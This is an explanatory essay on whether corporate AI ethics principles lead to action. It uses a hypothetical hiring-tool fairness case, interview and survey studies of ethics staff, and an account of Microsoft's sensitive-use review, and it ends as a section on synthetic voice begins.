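# Do AI ethics principles lead to action? The power to stop projects in corporate AI governance

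## What separates an ethics principle from the power to stop a project?

Corporate AI governance is the rules, staff and committees a company uses to decide what artificial intelligence (AI) to build, sell and release. Its best-known element is the ethics principle, a published statement of a value or aim, such as fairness, that a company says will guide its AI work. Microsoft, Google and IBM have all issued principles. Green (2021), introducing the journal issue *Technology Ethics in Action*, gives "AI systems should treat all people fairly" as a typical example. Companies publish much less about who, if anyone, may halt a project that breaks a principle, and much of the dispute over whether principles lead to action is about that power.

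Most AI principles date from the second half of the 2010s. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, searched worldwide for ethics guidelines and found 84 documents, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies had written 19 and government agencies 18. *Accountability in AI* (Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2021) put the count at about 100 by late 2020. The World Benchmarking Alliance (2026), which assesses 200 influential technology companies, found AI principles at 77 of them, up from 52 in 2023.

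The 84 documents share more vocabulary than substance. Justice or fairness appears in 68 of them, but Jobin and colleagues found that the issuers interpreted such words differently and disagreed about how to put them into practice.

### Why two managers can accept "be fair" and disagree

Suppose a company builds a hiring tool that reads job applications and recommends some applicants for interview. Its engineers train the tool on company records of which past employees their supervisors rated highly. Before the launch, a tester runs 1,000 applications through it, 500 from men and 500 from women. The tool scores the women lower on average, and it recommends 150 of the men (30%) and 90 of the women (18%).

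One manager looks at these figures and considers the tool fair because, in the company's records, a recommendation predicts a high rating equally well for men and women. A colleague considers it unfair because women would get three interviews for every five that went to men, and the supervisors whose ratings were used to train the tool may have underrated women. Both managers accept the principle "be fair", and neither has misunderstood it.

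Better engineering may not end the disagreement. Suppose the tool predicted ratings perfectly, so that the 150 men and 90 women it recommended were exactly the applicants who would earn high ones. To recommend men and women at the same rate and still fill 240 interviews, the company would have to pick 120 of each. It would drop 30 men who would have earned high ratings and add 30 women who would not. All of the recommended men would then earn high ratings, but only 90 of the 120 women (75%) would, so the company could not have both equal interview rates and equal accuracy. Somebody has to decide whether the supervisors' ratings deserve trust and how much a gap in interviews matters in itself, because nobody can work out either answer from the words "be fair."

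Engineers constantly have to decide what a principle means in practice. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) describes a conscientious engineer who takes the word "fairness" from a company policy, picks one plausible way to measure it and accepts unavoidable trade-offs against the other measures. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) traces this problem to the concepts themselves. Fairness and dignity are "essentially contested", meaning that people can sincerely and rationally interpret them in conflicting ways, depending on their wider political and moral beliefs. The conflict stays hidden until someone has to apply the principle that everyone signed.

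A company can settle part of the argument in advance by setting a bottom line, which here means the minimum a project must meet to go ahead, not profit. For the hiring tool, the company might require that the share of women recommended be at least 80% of the share of men. The tester's figures give 18 divided by 30, or 60%, so the tool fails. The manager who thought the tool fair may still think the standard is a bad one, but can no longer argue that the tool meets it. What happens to the launch still depends on who is allowed to act on the failure.

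### The five parts of stop authority

Stop authority is the recognised power of a person or body in a company to pause, restrict or cancel a project. A complete version has five parts:

- a trigger, meaning the fact or test result that sends a project to review or halts it (some AI developers now write triggers of this sort for dangerous capabilities);
- a decision-maker, whether a single executive or a committee;
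- a set of orders the decision-maker can give: refuse the project, pause it, restrict it, or approve it with conditions;
- a route for an override, which is a decision by someone more senior to go ahead despite the reviewers' objection;
- a resumption condition, or what must be true before paused work may restart.

Drug regulation offers a well-developed example of the power to stop a project. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can put a trial of an experimental drug on "clinical hold", under rules set out in its *IND Application Procedures*. The grounds include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury to participants, or too little information to judge that risk. The director of the FDA division that reviews the drug usually makes the decision, which can cover all of a sponsor's studies or only some. If a trial is already running, the sponsor may not recruit new participants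 and must normally take existing ones off the drug. A sponsor who disagrees can ask for reconsideration through an ombudsman and a dispute procedure, but cannot continue in the meantime. To restart, the sponsor must respond in writing to every deficiency the FDA listed. The FDA then has 30 days to review the response, and the trial cannot resume until the agency gives notice that it may.

The FDA is a government agency, though, whereas the people with authority to stop a project in a technology company are colleagues of those working on it. A closer parallel is the institutional review board (IRB), the committee that reviews research on human subjects at American universities and hospitals. Its powers come from federal rules, which Cal State East Bay's *Criteria for Approval or Suspension of Research* reproduces. An IRB may suspend or terminate research that departs from its requirements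 or that has led to unexpected serious harm, and it must state its reasons and report them promptly. Officials of the institution may reject a study that the IRB has approved, but they may not approve one that it has not.

The nearest general model for AI is a voluntary risk management framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023 and is now revising. Where a system presents an unacceptable level of risk, NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) recommends that development and deployment "cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". This sets a bottom line and a condition for resuming work. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), which lists the framework's recommended practices, adds an early "go/no-go" decision on whether to build the system, and clearly assigned responsibility for switching off systems that behave in ways inconsistent with their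 intended use. But NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is too much, subject to law and the norms of its sector. A company could therefore follow the framework and still set its bottom line so low that no project would fall below it.

### One hiring tool in three companies

Put the same hiring tool, with the same test result, into three companies that have all published the principle "be fair".

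The first has only principles. The tester sends the figures to the product manager, who has a launch date to meet. No rule requires anyone to discuss them. If the product manager happens to think that fairness means accurate prediction, the tool goes on sale. If the other manager had been given the job, it might not have. The tester can complain, though doing so may hurt the tester's career. Mittelstadt objects to this dependence on developers' personal convictions, on fear of bad publicity and on public outcry, because publicity works only while the public is paying attention.

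The second company has an advisory board, whose recommendations management can reject. The board reads the test result, hears both managers and recommends holding the launch until the engineers have retrained the tool. Management may well agree, in which case the board has achieved as much as a more powerful body could have. But management may instead add a warning to the user manual and launch on schedule. Only informal means of influence then remain. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists several: members can publish their view or resign, employees can threaten to leave, and shareholders can apply pressure. Most of these depend on other people paying attention to the dispute, which they may not do when it concerns a single hiring tool.

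In the third company, a review committee has stop authority. A tool with a ratio below 80% goes to the committee automatically, whatever the product manager thinks of the figures. The committee orders a pause, during which the engineers may keep testing the tool on old applications but may not use it on real applicants. Only the chief executive can override the order, and must do so in writing, with reasons that go to the board of directors. The pause ends when a new test shows a ratio of 80% or more. Three months later, the retrained tool recommends 29% of men and 25% of women, a ratio of 86%, and the company launches it.

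The companies differ when someone with power wants to go ahead anyway. If a company has only principles or an advisory board, the tool reaches the market unless a manager chooses to stop it. Under stop authority, the tool stays off the market unless the chief executive chooses to release it, and the record of that decision names the chief executive.

None of this guarantees a good result. The chief executive may override the stop the same day. The 80% rule would also miss a tool that scored women fairly but marked down everyone over fifty, because nobody wrote a trigger for age. And the manager who trusted the supervisors' ratings may have been right, in which case the company lost three months of sales because it chose a bad standard.

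Authority to stop a project from inside a company also lasts only as long as the company recognises it. Schuett and colleagues consider it very difficult, if not impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding on the company that employs its members, and senior management can disband the board. An outside board can bind a company by contract, but the worst legal consequence of ignoring it is liability for the breach. When they wrote, Meta's Oversight Board was the only AI ethics board that could make binding decisions, and its power covers content moderation on Facebook and Instagram.

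### Are principles worth anything without enforcement?

Mittelstadt makes the standard case that principles alone are not enough by comparing AI development with medicine. AI principles closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics, which has given them some credibility. But Mittelstadt argues that medicine has four things AI development lacks. First, doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and owe the patient a legal duty of loyalty, whereas a developer's main duty is to the company and its shareholders. Second, medicine has a long professional history in which scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study led to new rules. Third, it has tested methods for putting broad commitments into daily practice, including ethics committees and licensing. Fourth, negligent doctors can lose their licence to practise, while most countries don't require software engineers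 to have one.

Two studies that Mittelstadt cites also weaken the claim that publishing a code is enough to change conduct. The first, a meta-analysis of research on unethical behaviour at work, found that having a code made no discernible difference unless the organisation built it into its culture and actively enforced it. The second found that the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. Both studies concern individuals, and the meta-analysis covers workplaces in general, so neither directly measures whether a company will cancel a product.

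A harsher criticism is that some companies never intended to change. Ethics washing means using talk of ethics to improve a reputation without changing conduct. Green calls the technology industry's ethics "vague and toothless" and argues that it lets companies defuse criticism and resist regulation. Companies have an incentive to do this, because signing a code without enforceable duties gains them trust while committing them to almost nothing. Schiff and colleagues prefer a more charitable reading, in which a company is a coalition of people with competing aims, some of whom sincerely support the principles while others protect revenue. Motives are hard to establish from outside, and both descriptions could fit the same company. Outsiders could more easily check whether anyone in the company can stop a launch if companies disclosed more. In the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector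 progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*, only 24 of the 200 companies explained how they govern AI internally. Others may have private arrangements, but outsiders cannot rely on them.

The reply to Mittelstadt is that, at a company with no stated principles, a reviewer who halts the hiring tool can offer only a personal objection, and the product manager can fairly ask who authorised it. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) accepts that principles are vague and carry little accountability, but proposes using them as a "North Star" for internal audits. Before a launch, auditors would ask how the system might fail to achieve each declared principle and treat those failures as the risks to examine. In Schuett and colleagues' example of a principle supplying grounds for refusal, a board might rule that releasing an easily misused model would breach Google's commitment to "be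 socially beneficial". Outsiders can also hold a company to the principles it has made public.

The rules for research on human subjects suggest that vagueness is the lesser problem. An IRB must find that the risks to subjects are "reasonable in relation to anticipated benefits" and that the selection of subjects is "equitable". Those words are hardly more precise than "be fair", and two members of a board could disagree about them as much as the two managers did. But the research cannot proceed while they argue, because nobody else in the institution may approve it.

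## Do principles change products when the ethics staff cannot stop a launch?

Many technology companies have published AI ethics principles and hired people to apply them. These ethics staff test products for bias, advise engineers and write assessments, but most of those who have described their work to researchers could not hold back a launch. In interviews between 2019 and 2023, they made much the same complaint, that they could usually find a problem but often could not get anyone to fix it.

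Sociologists call this kind of gap decoupling. The term covers gaps between an organisation's formal policy and its daily practice, and between that practice and its results. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, trace the idea to research from the 1970s on organisations under outside pressure. These organisations set up formal structures that make them look legitimate, while their core work continues much as before. The paper's example is a school principal who introduces a plan for better teaching but rarely visits classrooms to see whether teachers follow it.

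The company behind the hiring tool that recommended 30% of the men and 18% of the women might require a fairness test for every product but never test this one, which would be a gap between policy and practice. Or it might run the test, file a careful report and still sell the tool unchanged, which would be a gap between practice and results. Outsiders will find the second gap harder to spot, because the company can truthfully say that it tests everything it sells. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, two scholars of organisations, argued in 2012 that it had also become the more common of the two. When the public demands transparency, a company that ignores its own policy looks dishonest, so it has a reason to carry out the policy whether or not doing so changes anything.

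Unlike ethics washing, decoupling doesn't require bad faith. Most of the ethics workers who spoke to Ali and colleagues found product teams friendly and willing to help, but the workers' recommendations often had no effect.

### Does reading a code change a developer's choices?

Perhaps developers don't have the principles in mind when they make decisions. If so, showing them a code of ethics should help. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this with the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, the experiment that Mittelstadt cites. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States, and asked each to imagine having just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on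 the ACM code, saw a short version of it and could open the full text. The control group read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards.

All participants then read 11 short dilemmas and, for each, chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Seven of the dilemmas came from questions that programmers had posted on Stack Exchange, on topics such as collecting user data or being honest with a customer. The other four came from an earlier study of corporate codes.

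The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 answers, among students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen diesel scandal, in which software in the cars cut emissions only when it detected an inspection. Of the professionals who had seen the code, 21 of 49 (43%) said they would write software to evade a test, compared with 21 of 56 (38%) in the control group. Yet 100 of the 105 professionals said that ethical behaviour was probably or definitely important for success in an organisation.

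Knowing about a scandal may have influenced students more than knowing the code of ethics. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen case when asked whether they had recognised any news stories, and none of them would write the test-evading software. But the study did not assign students to know about the case, so these 19 may have differed from their classmates in other ways.

The experiment has limits, all of which weaken its evidence against codes. It measured what people said they would do, and with 168 participants it could have missed a small effect. The control group had also heard that the company was ethical, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general assurance. Several experiments in other fields found that people who had seen a code made fewer unethical choices, though others found no effect. McNamara and colleagues give good reason to doubt that handing developers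 a document will change much, but their experiment doesn't show what happens when a company employs someone to argue for the document, as in the interview studies.

### Launch dates, metrics and reorganisations

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Most interviewees were current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and four worked in machine learning without an ethics role. The researchers also spent about 40 hours in 2022 watching talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics. They found three main barriers.

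The first was the launch date. Product managers controlled time and money, and senior leaders expected frequent releases. One former employee of a large company recalled that nobody was hostile to ethics suggestions, but teams would say, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Teams also tended to ask for advice late, sometimes after training the model. By then a serious remedy, such as collecting better data, would have meant missing the date. Another former employee said that sometimes no vice-president was willing to defend the ethics team for getting in the way of a launch.

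Several interviewees wanted a trigger early in development, which would have helped with the timing but not with the vice-presidents.

The second barrier was metrics. Technology companies often judge teams by a few "North Star" metrics, such as revenue or monthly users, and promotions can depend on them. A doctoral student who had interned at a company that depended on keeping users engaged described the job as looking for proof that leaving the system alone would cost the company more money than slowing it down. The intern never saw evidence that concrete, so the company went on maximising engagement. If the company had set a minimum standard for launch, the product team would have had to prove that the system met it.

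Some engineers would have welcomed a minimum standard. When one ethics worker recommended software for measuring how a model performed for different groups, engineers asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%. Often the ethics worker could not answer because the company had not set a required score.

Reorganisations were the third barrier. Companies rearranged their teams so often that one intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier staff had already tried. These changes hurt ethics workers more than most because they relied on personal relationships to do their work. One made sure to find out who had the most influence on each product team before presenting any results, work that has to be repeated after a reorganisation. A formal power to stop a project belongs to a post or committee, so it is more likely to survive a change of boss, though the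 company could still abolish the post or committee.

Two smaller pieces of evidence suggest that some product teams had little contact with the ethics staff. A director at a large company told the interviewer that there had never been a need to consult its fairness team, and that ethics problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed, although academics had criticised the director's part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company. Six acquaintances are not a representative sample, but the result is still surprising.

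In an earlier study, *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) looked for the causes in the industry's beliefs. They talked to "ethics owners", a term they based on the corporate use of "own" to mean "be responsible for". They concluded that ethics work was in tension with older commitments to meritocracy, technological solutionism (the belief that technology can fix most problems) and market fundamentalism (the belief that markets make the best decisions). They also warned that these commitments might absorb the ethics work. The intern's assignment looks like an example, because the company was willing to hear an ethical objection only if someone could restate it as a loss of money.

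### Finding a problem and getting it fixed

In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) asked more directly whether ethics work changed products. Between February and July 2023 they interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Half were at social media companies and half at companies that sell mainly to other businesses. Some companies had well-established review processes, while others were hiring their first full-time ethics staff.

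The interviewees had much more control over identifying and measuring problems than over fixing them. This is because a measurement requires little from the product team and commits it to nothing, whereas a fix may take weeks or remove a feature the team wants to sell. One ethics team got a fairness metric built into the system its company used to compare product versions, so that engineers would see it next to the business metrics, but getting people to act on it was harder.

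An applied scientist recalled that the ethics team was given three months before a major launch and told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The scientist's employer had well-defined AI ethics guidelines and release procedures, and ethics work was part of daily practice, but the launch date was fixed and no test result could change it.

The work still had some effect. The same scientist described a dispute over a generative AI product, in which the ethics team wanted to restrict some sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team thought the feature was too exciting to weaken. It kept the feature as it was but accepted the stricter recommendations for other parts of the system. The ethics staff therefore made the product somewhat safer, but only in the parts the product team agreed to change.

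Other fixes were hurried. One company compiled a list of blocked words before public demonstrations of its new products, and the list broke other systems at the company. Interviewees at different companies said staff had already known about some of the faults that dominated the news after a generative AI release, but nobody had made fixing them a priority.

The most encouraging accounts came from companies with a compulsory release process. Named people reviewed and approved a product at several stages, and product teams expected this just as they expected a privacy or security review. Ethics staff could insist on essential changes before release and leave changes that took longer for later versions. Ahlawat and colleagues found that this process strengthened the ethics staff in negotiations, although arguments over who owned the decision continued.

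This is the closest the interviews come to comparing companies with and without stop authority, and the comparison is weak. Ahlawat and colleagues did not sort the eight companies by who could halt a launch, or count how many products changed at each. They found participants through LinkedIn, personal contacts, online groups and referrals, and people with a grievance may be more willing to talk than people without one. Many of the people Ali and colleagues approached refused, some because of non-disclosure agreements or their company's lawyers. Fifty or so volunteers can explain convincingly how ethics work gets stuck, but not how often it does or how much difference stop authority would have made.

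*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) reports a broader survey of people who check algorithms for bias and other faults. The survey received 152 responses in the autumn of 2021, including 56 from people who had worked on an audit themselves. Only 12 of those 56 described themselves as in-house auditors. Others were contractors, independent researchers or journalists.

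Among the auditors, 80% had recommended changes that the owner of the system did not make. This figure is easy to misread. It counts auditors who had met at least one refusal, so it is compatible with companies accepting most of the recommendations they received. The answers about what auditors lacked say more about power:

| What the auditor lacked | Auditors, out of 43 |
|---|---|
| A commitment to fix problems within a set time | 28 (65%) |
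| Power to require specific changes before deployment | 23 (53%) |
| Power to require changes in engineering practices | 22 (51%) |
| Access to the system's technical inputs | 15 (35%) |
| Access to the people building or deploying the system | 10 (23%) |

More auditors lacked authority than access. None of the in-house auditors reported lacking the data or technical access they needed, compared with 58% of contractors and 50% of independent auditors. Two years later, ethics staff similarly told Ahlawat and colleagues that they could measure more than they could change.

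The survey probably leans towards critics. Only 57 of the respondents came from the researchers' list of invited experts. The other 95 answered a public call, which went out on social media and in the newsletter of the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against harm from AI. Public information is also biased, because companies seldom publish in-house audits or say what they did about them. Costanza-Chock and colleagues mention one exception, a 2018 Reuters report that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Other projects may have ended the same way without outsiders learning of it.

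### What did move product teams

Legal arguments worked best for ethics staff. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees said that if a single lawyer declared something a regulatory requirement, no amount of disagreement among executives would matter. The legal department in those companies had something close to the authority to stop projects, and ethics staff learned to use that authority by pointing to existing or expected laws on privacy and civil rights, and to the cost of a lawsuit.

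Ethics staff talked about product quality when the law gave them no help. A doctoral student who had worked at several companies told Ali and colleagues that she very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers. Instead, she offered to help them make a better product, and nobody objected. Some ethics staff used this approach as a tactic, but others believed that an ethical product was one that worked well for everybody.

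A public crisis could briefly give ethics teams more influence over products. During elections, unrest or bad publicity, companies asked these teams to act fast and let them change models in ways that product teams would normally have resisted. Some of these changes outlasted the crisis. One engineer built a way to distinguish types of sensitive content for high-risk periods, and it grew into a broader, permanent project.

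For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations in late 2019. Most of the organisations already acted only under outside pressure, and 11 of the 26 practitioners were doing responsible AI work as volunteers. In the auditor survey, 89% agreed at least somewhat that companies do not act on ethical problems with AI unless they face public pressure.

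None of this covers problems that are legal, unprofitable to fix and not in the news. A product manager who worked on fairness told Ahlawat and colleagues that if there was no legal risk in the near future and fairness would clearly hurt the product, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today." Problems that affect few people are the least likely to be fixed, because fixing them barely changes a product's main metrics. An engineer who wanted to improve local community content on a social media platform met resistance for that reason. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the "minimum viable product", the most basic version of a product that a company can release.

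The lawyers would take an immediate interest if the hiring tool showed a gap between men and women. Suppose it also marked down good applicants from small rural colleges. If no law forbade this and the employers who bought the tool were happy with their hires, the ethics staff could rely only on the principle "be fair".

Legal pressure also has side effects. Some interviewees said that compliance had taken over their teams' time and displaced work on explaining AI decisions to users. Several people told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that fear of liability made companies less willing to look for problems, since a company that has tested for discrimination can no longer say it didn't know. Vague laws can also lead to decoupling. Ahlawat and colleagues draw on the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who argues that companies responded to loosely worded privacy laws with policies and paperwork, which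 courts came to accept as evidence of compliance whether or not privacy had improved. Ahlawat and colleagues therefore want AI laws to set specific standards for matters such as accuracy and fairness, with real penalties.

### Has anything changed since?

The last of these interviews took place in the summer of 2023, when companies were just beginning to rush generative AI into their products. Some of the people interviewed lost their jobs in layoffs before or soon after they spoke. The pattern may have weakened or worsened since then.

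A 2025 paper, *Responsible AI in the Software Industry*, reports interviews with 25 software practitioners about how they apply responsible AI principles. The practitioners often dealt with fairness, inclusiveness and reliability, but gave less attention to transparency and accountability. This fits the older pattern well, since engineers can work on fairness or reliability within a product, while accountability usually depends on someone higher up. But this is another small interview study, and it covers engineering practice more than who can halt a release.

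Counts of company disclosures are less personal and cover far more companies. In the World Benchmarking Alliance's totals for 2025, 77 of the 200 companies assessed had AI principles and 24 explained their internal governance, so at least 53 published principles without explaining who ensures they are followed. Nine companies published principles for the first time in 2025, down from 19 in 2024, and prominent firms such as Oracle, Uber and Spotify still had none.

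The Alliance also looked for human rights impact assessments, which examine whom a system might harm and how. None of the 200 companies showed that it had done a comprehensive assessment of its AI systems. Some said they did such assessments but rarely disclosed which systems they had covered or what they had found. Microsoft came closest, with an assessment it had commissioned of technologies it licenses to law enforcement agencies.

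However, far more companies acknowledged AI as a material risk to their business than in 2023. These figures all count what companies publish, not what they do, but they show that companies have not generally begun to disclose their practices. In 2025, an outsider could seldom check whether a particular company's ethics staff had more power than those interviewed in 2023.

### Should product managers have the last word?

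Quite a few of the ethics staff who spoke to Ahlawat and colleagues did not want the power to stop a launch. They saw their role as providing accurate information, and thought they lacked the background to decide what a product should do or which trade-offs to accept. One of them was the applied scientist whose team had been given three months to do its best. The scientist was frustrated by product teams that compromised on ethics to move faster, but thought it right that product managers made the final decision, because a model also had to be useful to people and affordable to run.

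There is a reasonable case for leaving the launch decision to product managers. A product manager hears from users, knows what a delay would cost and is accountable if the product fails. An ethics specialist who sees only the risks may block something that would have helped many people. Several interviewees also doubted that anyone could foresee every problem before release. They preferred to launch a product openly labelled as experimental, watch how people used it and correct it.

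Product managers whose careers depend on launch dates and user numbers have a personal reason to discount bad news, even when it is accurate. Better information won't remove that reason. The intern's experience suggests that managers can always ask for a little more proof.

Choosing among acceptable versions of a product is a different decision from allowing a launch below the company's minimum. The first is a trade-off, and the product manager's knowledge matters a lot in making it. A company could let the manager of the hiring tool choose between a version with a ratio of 85% and a less accurate one with a ratio of 95%, and still forbid the manager to launch one with a ratio of 60%. The applied scientist's argument about usefulness and cost is a good reason to let the manager choose between 85% and 95%, but a much weaker reason to let the manager waive the 80% rule. It is also a good reason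 to consult product managers when the company writes that rule.

Participants in a workshop held as part of Rakova and colleagues' research recommended that companies make it possible to veto a project at several levels of the organisation. A small minority of Ali and colleagues' interviewees already worked with something similar. Their companies required an impact assessment at the start of development, and a committee had to review and approve any product classed as a "sensitive use" in the assessment.

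## How does Microsoft's review of sensitive uses work, and what can it order?

Microsoft is one of the companies that require extra review for a "sensitive use" of AI. It adopted six AI principles in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. In 2019 it set up the Office of Responsible AI, a central team that writes the company's AI rules and reviews its riskier projects. Microsoft has published one version of those rules and several descriptions of the review, so outsiders can follow most of the process, but they can't see how often projects fail it.

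The rules make up the Responsible AI Standard. Microsoft wrote a first version in 2019, published a second in 2022 and announced a rewritten one in 2026.

### From an idea to a report

Microsoft's published 2022 Standard requires a team building any AI system to complete an impact assessment early, usually while it is still deciding what the product is for. The team describes each intended use, the people the system may affect and how a failure could harm them. Reviewers in the team's part of the company must approve the assessment before development starts. This addresses a complaint from Ali and colleagues' interviewees that teams asked for advice too late. The team must update the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new stage of release.

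The team also checks its project against two lists. Restricted uses are those on which the Office of Responsible AI has placed specific limits, typically on whether Microsoft may develop or deploy the system at all. A project is a sensitive use if someone could foreseeably use or misuse it in a way that would:

- have a consequential effect on a person's legal status or life opportunities;
- risk significant physical or psychological injury;
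- restrict or undermine people's human rights.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) gives an example of each: a system that prioritises access to healthcare, a safety alert system in a factory, and cameras in public spaces that could limit the right to assemble. A team whose project meets any of the three criteria must report it to the Office of Responsible AI. The criteria are broad, since they include misuse, but the process depends on employees recognising and reporting sensitive uses.

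The hiring tool would meet the first criterion because it affects who gets a job. It would also fall under the 2022 Standard's fairness rules for fields such as employment, housing and healthcare. The team would have to set in advance the largest gap it would accept between the rates at which the tool recommended men and women. Suppose the team chose the 80% rule and the tool scored 60%. The team would have to rethink the design, record any "justifiable factors" behind the remaining gap and tell customers about it. The fairness rules would not forbid the team from selling the tool after that, and the team would have chosen the target itself. The sensitive use review matters more because people outside the team set the conditions.

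### Who makes the decision?

*Governing AI*, a Microsoft policy paper from May 2023, gives the company's fullest account of the review. The Sensitive Uses team, part of the Office of Responsible AI, sorts the incoming reports. It works through each case with the project's staff and their Responsible AI Champion, an employee whom managers appoint to promote the Standard within a product, engineering or sales group. The reviewers read the impact assessment and consult specialists elsewhere in the company. They take new or especially high-impact cases to the Sensitive Uses Panel, whose members include experts in engineering, human rights, law and policy.

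Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, an undated training module for customers, describes a longer escalation process. A champion takes a difficult case to a working group of the Aether Committee, a body of researchers, engineers and policy experts that advises on the AI principles. The working group can pass the case to the full committee, which advises Microsoft's most senior executives. Those executives make the final decision on novel, high-impact cases. The review began under Aether before moving to the Office of Responsible AI in 2019, which may explain the difference.

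Executives also supervise the programme as a whole. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, lead a Responsible AI Council that meets every quarter. A committee of the board of directors receives regular reports.

The 2022 Standard explicitly gives the Office of Responsible AI a decision in one situation, when a system can't meet the release criteria for a sensitive use that demands higher quality than its ordinary uses. The office then reviews the results and decides how to proceed. For some other criteria, such as those for human oversight, a team whose system falls short only has to agree with its reviewers on a plan for managing the gap until the team can close it.

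Microsoft is less clear about refusals. In the training module, teams were at times "advised to not proceed", while in *Governing AI* the company "declined" projects after a review. The difference would matter if someone rejected the advice, such as a vice-president who wanted the sale. Neither account explains whether the Office of Responsible AI can refuse a project on its own authority, or whether executives who override it must give written reasons, as the chief executive must in the third of the hiring-tool companies. Microsoft's review clearly has a trigger and a way to escalate cases to top executives, but an outsider can't tell who would be responsible for an override.

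### Conditions, refusals and later checks

The review usually ends in conditional approval. The Sensitive Uses team sets requirements specific to the project, beyond those in the Standard, and the project must meet them to go ahead.

The safeguards that follow a review can be specific, as they were for Smart Impression, a medical product that drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. The main danger is a draft that doesn't match the radiologist's findings. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) lists the safeguards that followed the review. The feature is off until the radiologist asks for a draft, and no draft can enter a patient's record until the radiologist has reviewed and signed it. Microsoft also tried the feature with over 100 radiologists before a wider release. By the end of the public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged.

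Copilot Cowork is an AI agent that can send emails and arrange meetings for a user. Its safeguards require it to get the user's permission before it sends or changes anything, and to refuse requests to evaluate an individual employee's performance. Microsoft gave it to a limited group of customers in March 2026 and released it generally in June.

The review also led Microsoft to restrict who can buy some services. Under its Limited Access policy, a customer must apply, state the intended use and choose from a list of uses that Microsoft accepts. This matters because much of the harm from general tools depends on the buyer.

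The 2022 Standard also requires checks after release. A team must reassess its system against the sensitive and restricted definitions every year, keep measuring its performance, and have a plan for withdrawing it that states how long withdrawal would take. If evidence shows that the system doesn't work for one of its intended uses, the team must either stop advertising that use and warn existing customers, fix the problem, or discontinue the system. These options give a team considerable room to keep selling a faulty product while fixing it.

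### What did the 2026 rewrite change?

The rewritten Standard has one chapter on AI that Microsoft develops and a new one on other companies' AI applications that it deploys, for its own staff or on its websites and products. Each part of the development chapter has core requirements, which always apply, and scenario requirements for cases such as AI agents or the most advanced models. Microsoft can update the scenario requirements without rewriting the rest. One new set, for chatbots that hold open-ended, personal conversations, requires techniques to discourage users from becoming emotionally entangled with them.

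The clearest limit is in the chapter on deployment, where uses in restricted categories "cannot proceed". Sensitive uses still go to review, under essentially the same three criteria as in 2023. Microsoft had already added to the restricted list in response to the European Union's AI Act, which bans practices such as social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or character). Some of the firmest limits therefore follow the law, which fits what ethics staff elsewhere told Ahlawat and colleagues about the power of legal arguments.

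Microsoft has also changed how it sorts generative AI products by risk. Employees answer a short set of factual questions, and a tool then shows them which requirements apply. This should make the sorting depend less on an employee's opinion of what is risky, although it still relies on accurate answers.

### How many projects does the review refuse?

Microsoft has reported the number of sensitive use cases for irregular and overlapping periods:

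| Period | Cases | What Microsoft disclosed about them |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 to May 2023 | Over 600 | Almost 150 came after June 2022 |
| 2023 | 300 | Nearly 70% involved generative AI |
| 2024 | No total | 77% involved generative AI; health and life sciences was the largest field |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | Over 450 | Over 30% involved AI agents or similar autonomy; nearly 30% were custom products for customers |

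The figures for 2023 come from Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), which gives a total of over 900 cases since 2019. By June 2026 the total had passed 1,900. In the latest year, nearly 21% of the custom products were for healthcare and life sciences and 10% were for financial services. Microsoft reviews generative AI releases separately, and that review handled more than 1,300 cases in 2024 and nearly 2,500 in the year to June 2026.

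Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 report gives the number of sensitive uses that Microsoft refused, paused or sent back, so the share of the 1,900 cases that it refused can't be calculated from the published figures. The four sensitive use case studies in the reports, two in each, all end with a release. *Governing AI* confirms that Microsoft has declined some projects but names only one.

A count of refusals would be useful but hard to interpret, because salespeople who know the rules may drop doubtful deals before reporting them, so a strict policy could produce few formal refusals. The number of conditions imposed, and of launches they delayed, would better indicate how often the review changes a product. Individual cases are the best available evidence, though Microsoft chose which ones to publicise.

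### A synthetic voice, after two years of debate

Custom Neural Voice creates a synthetic voice that sounds nearly identical to a real person's. It can preserve the voice of someone who is about to lose the ability to speak, and companies such as AT&T have used it. A fraudster or a political campaign could also use it to fake a recording of someone saying something they never said.

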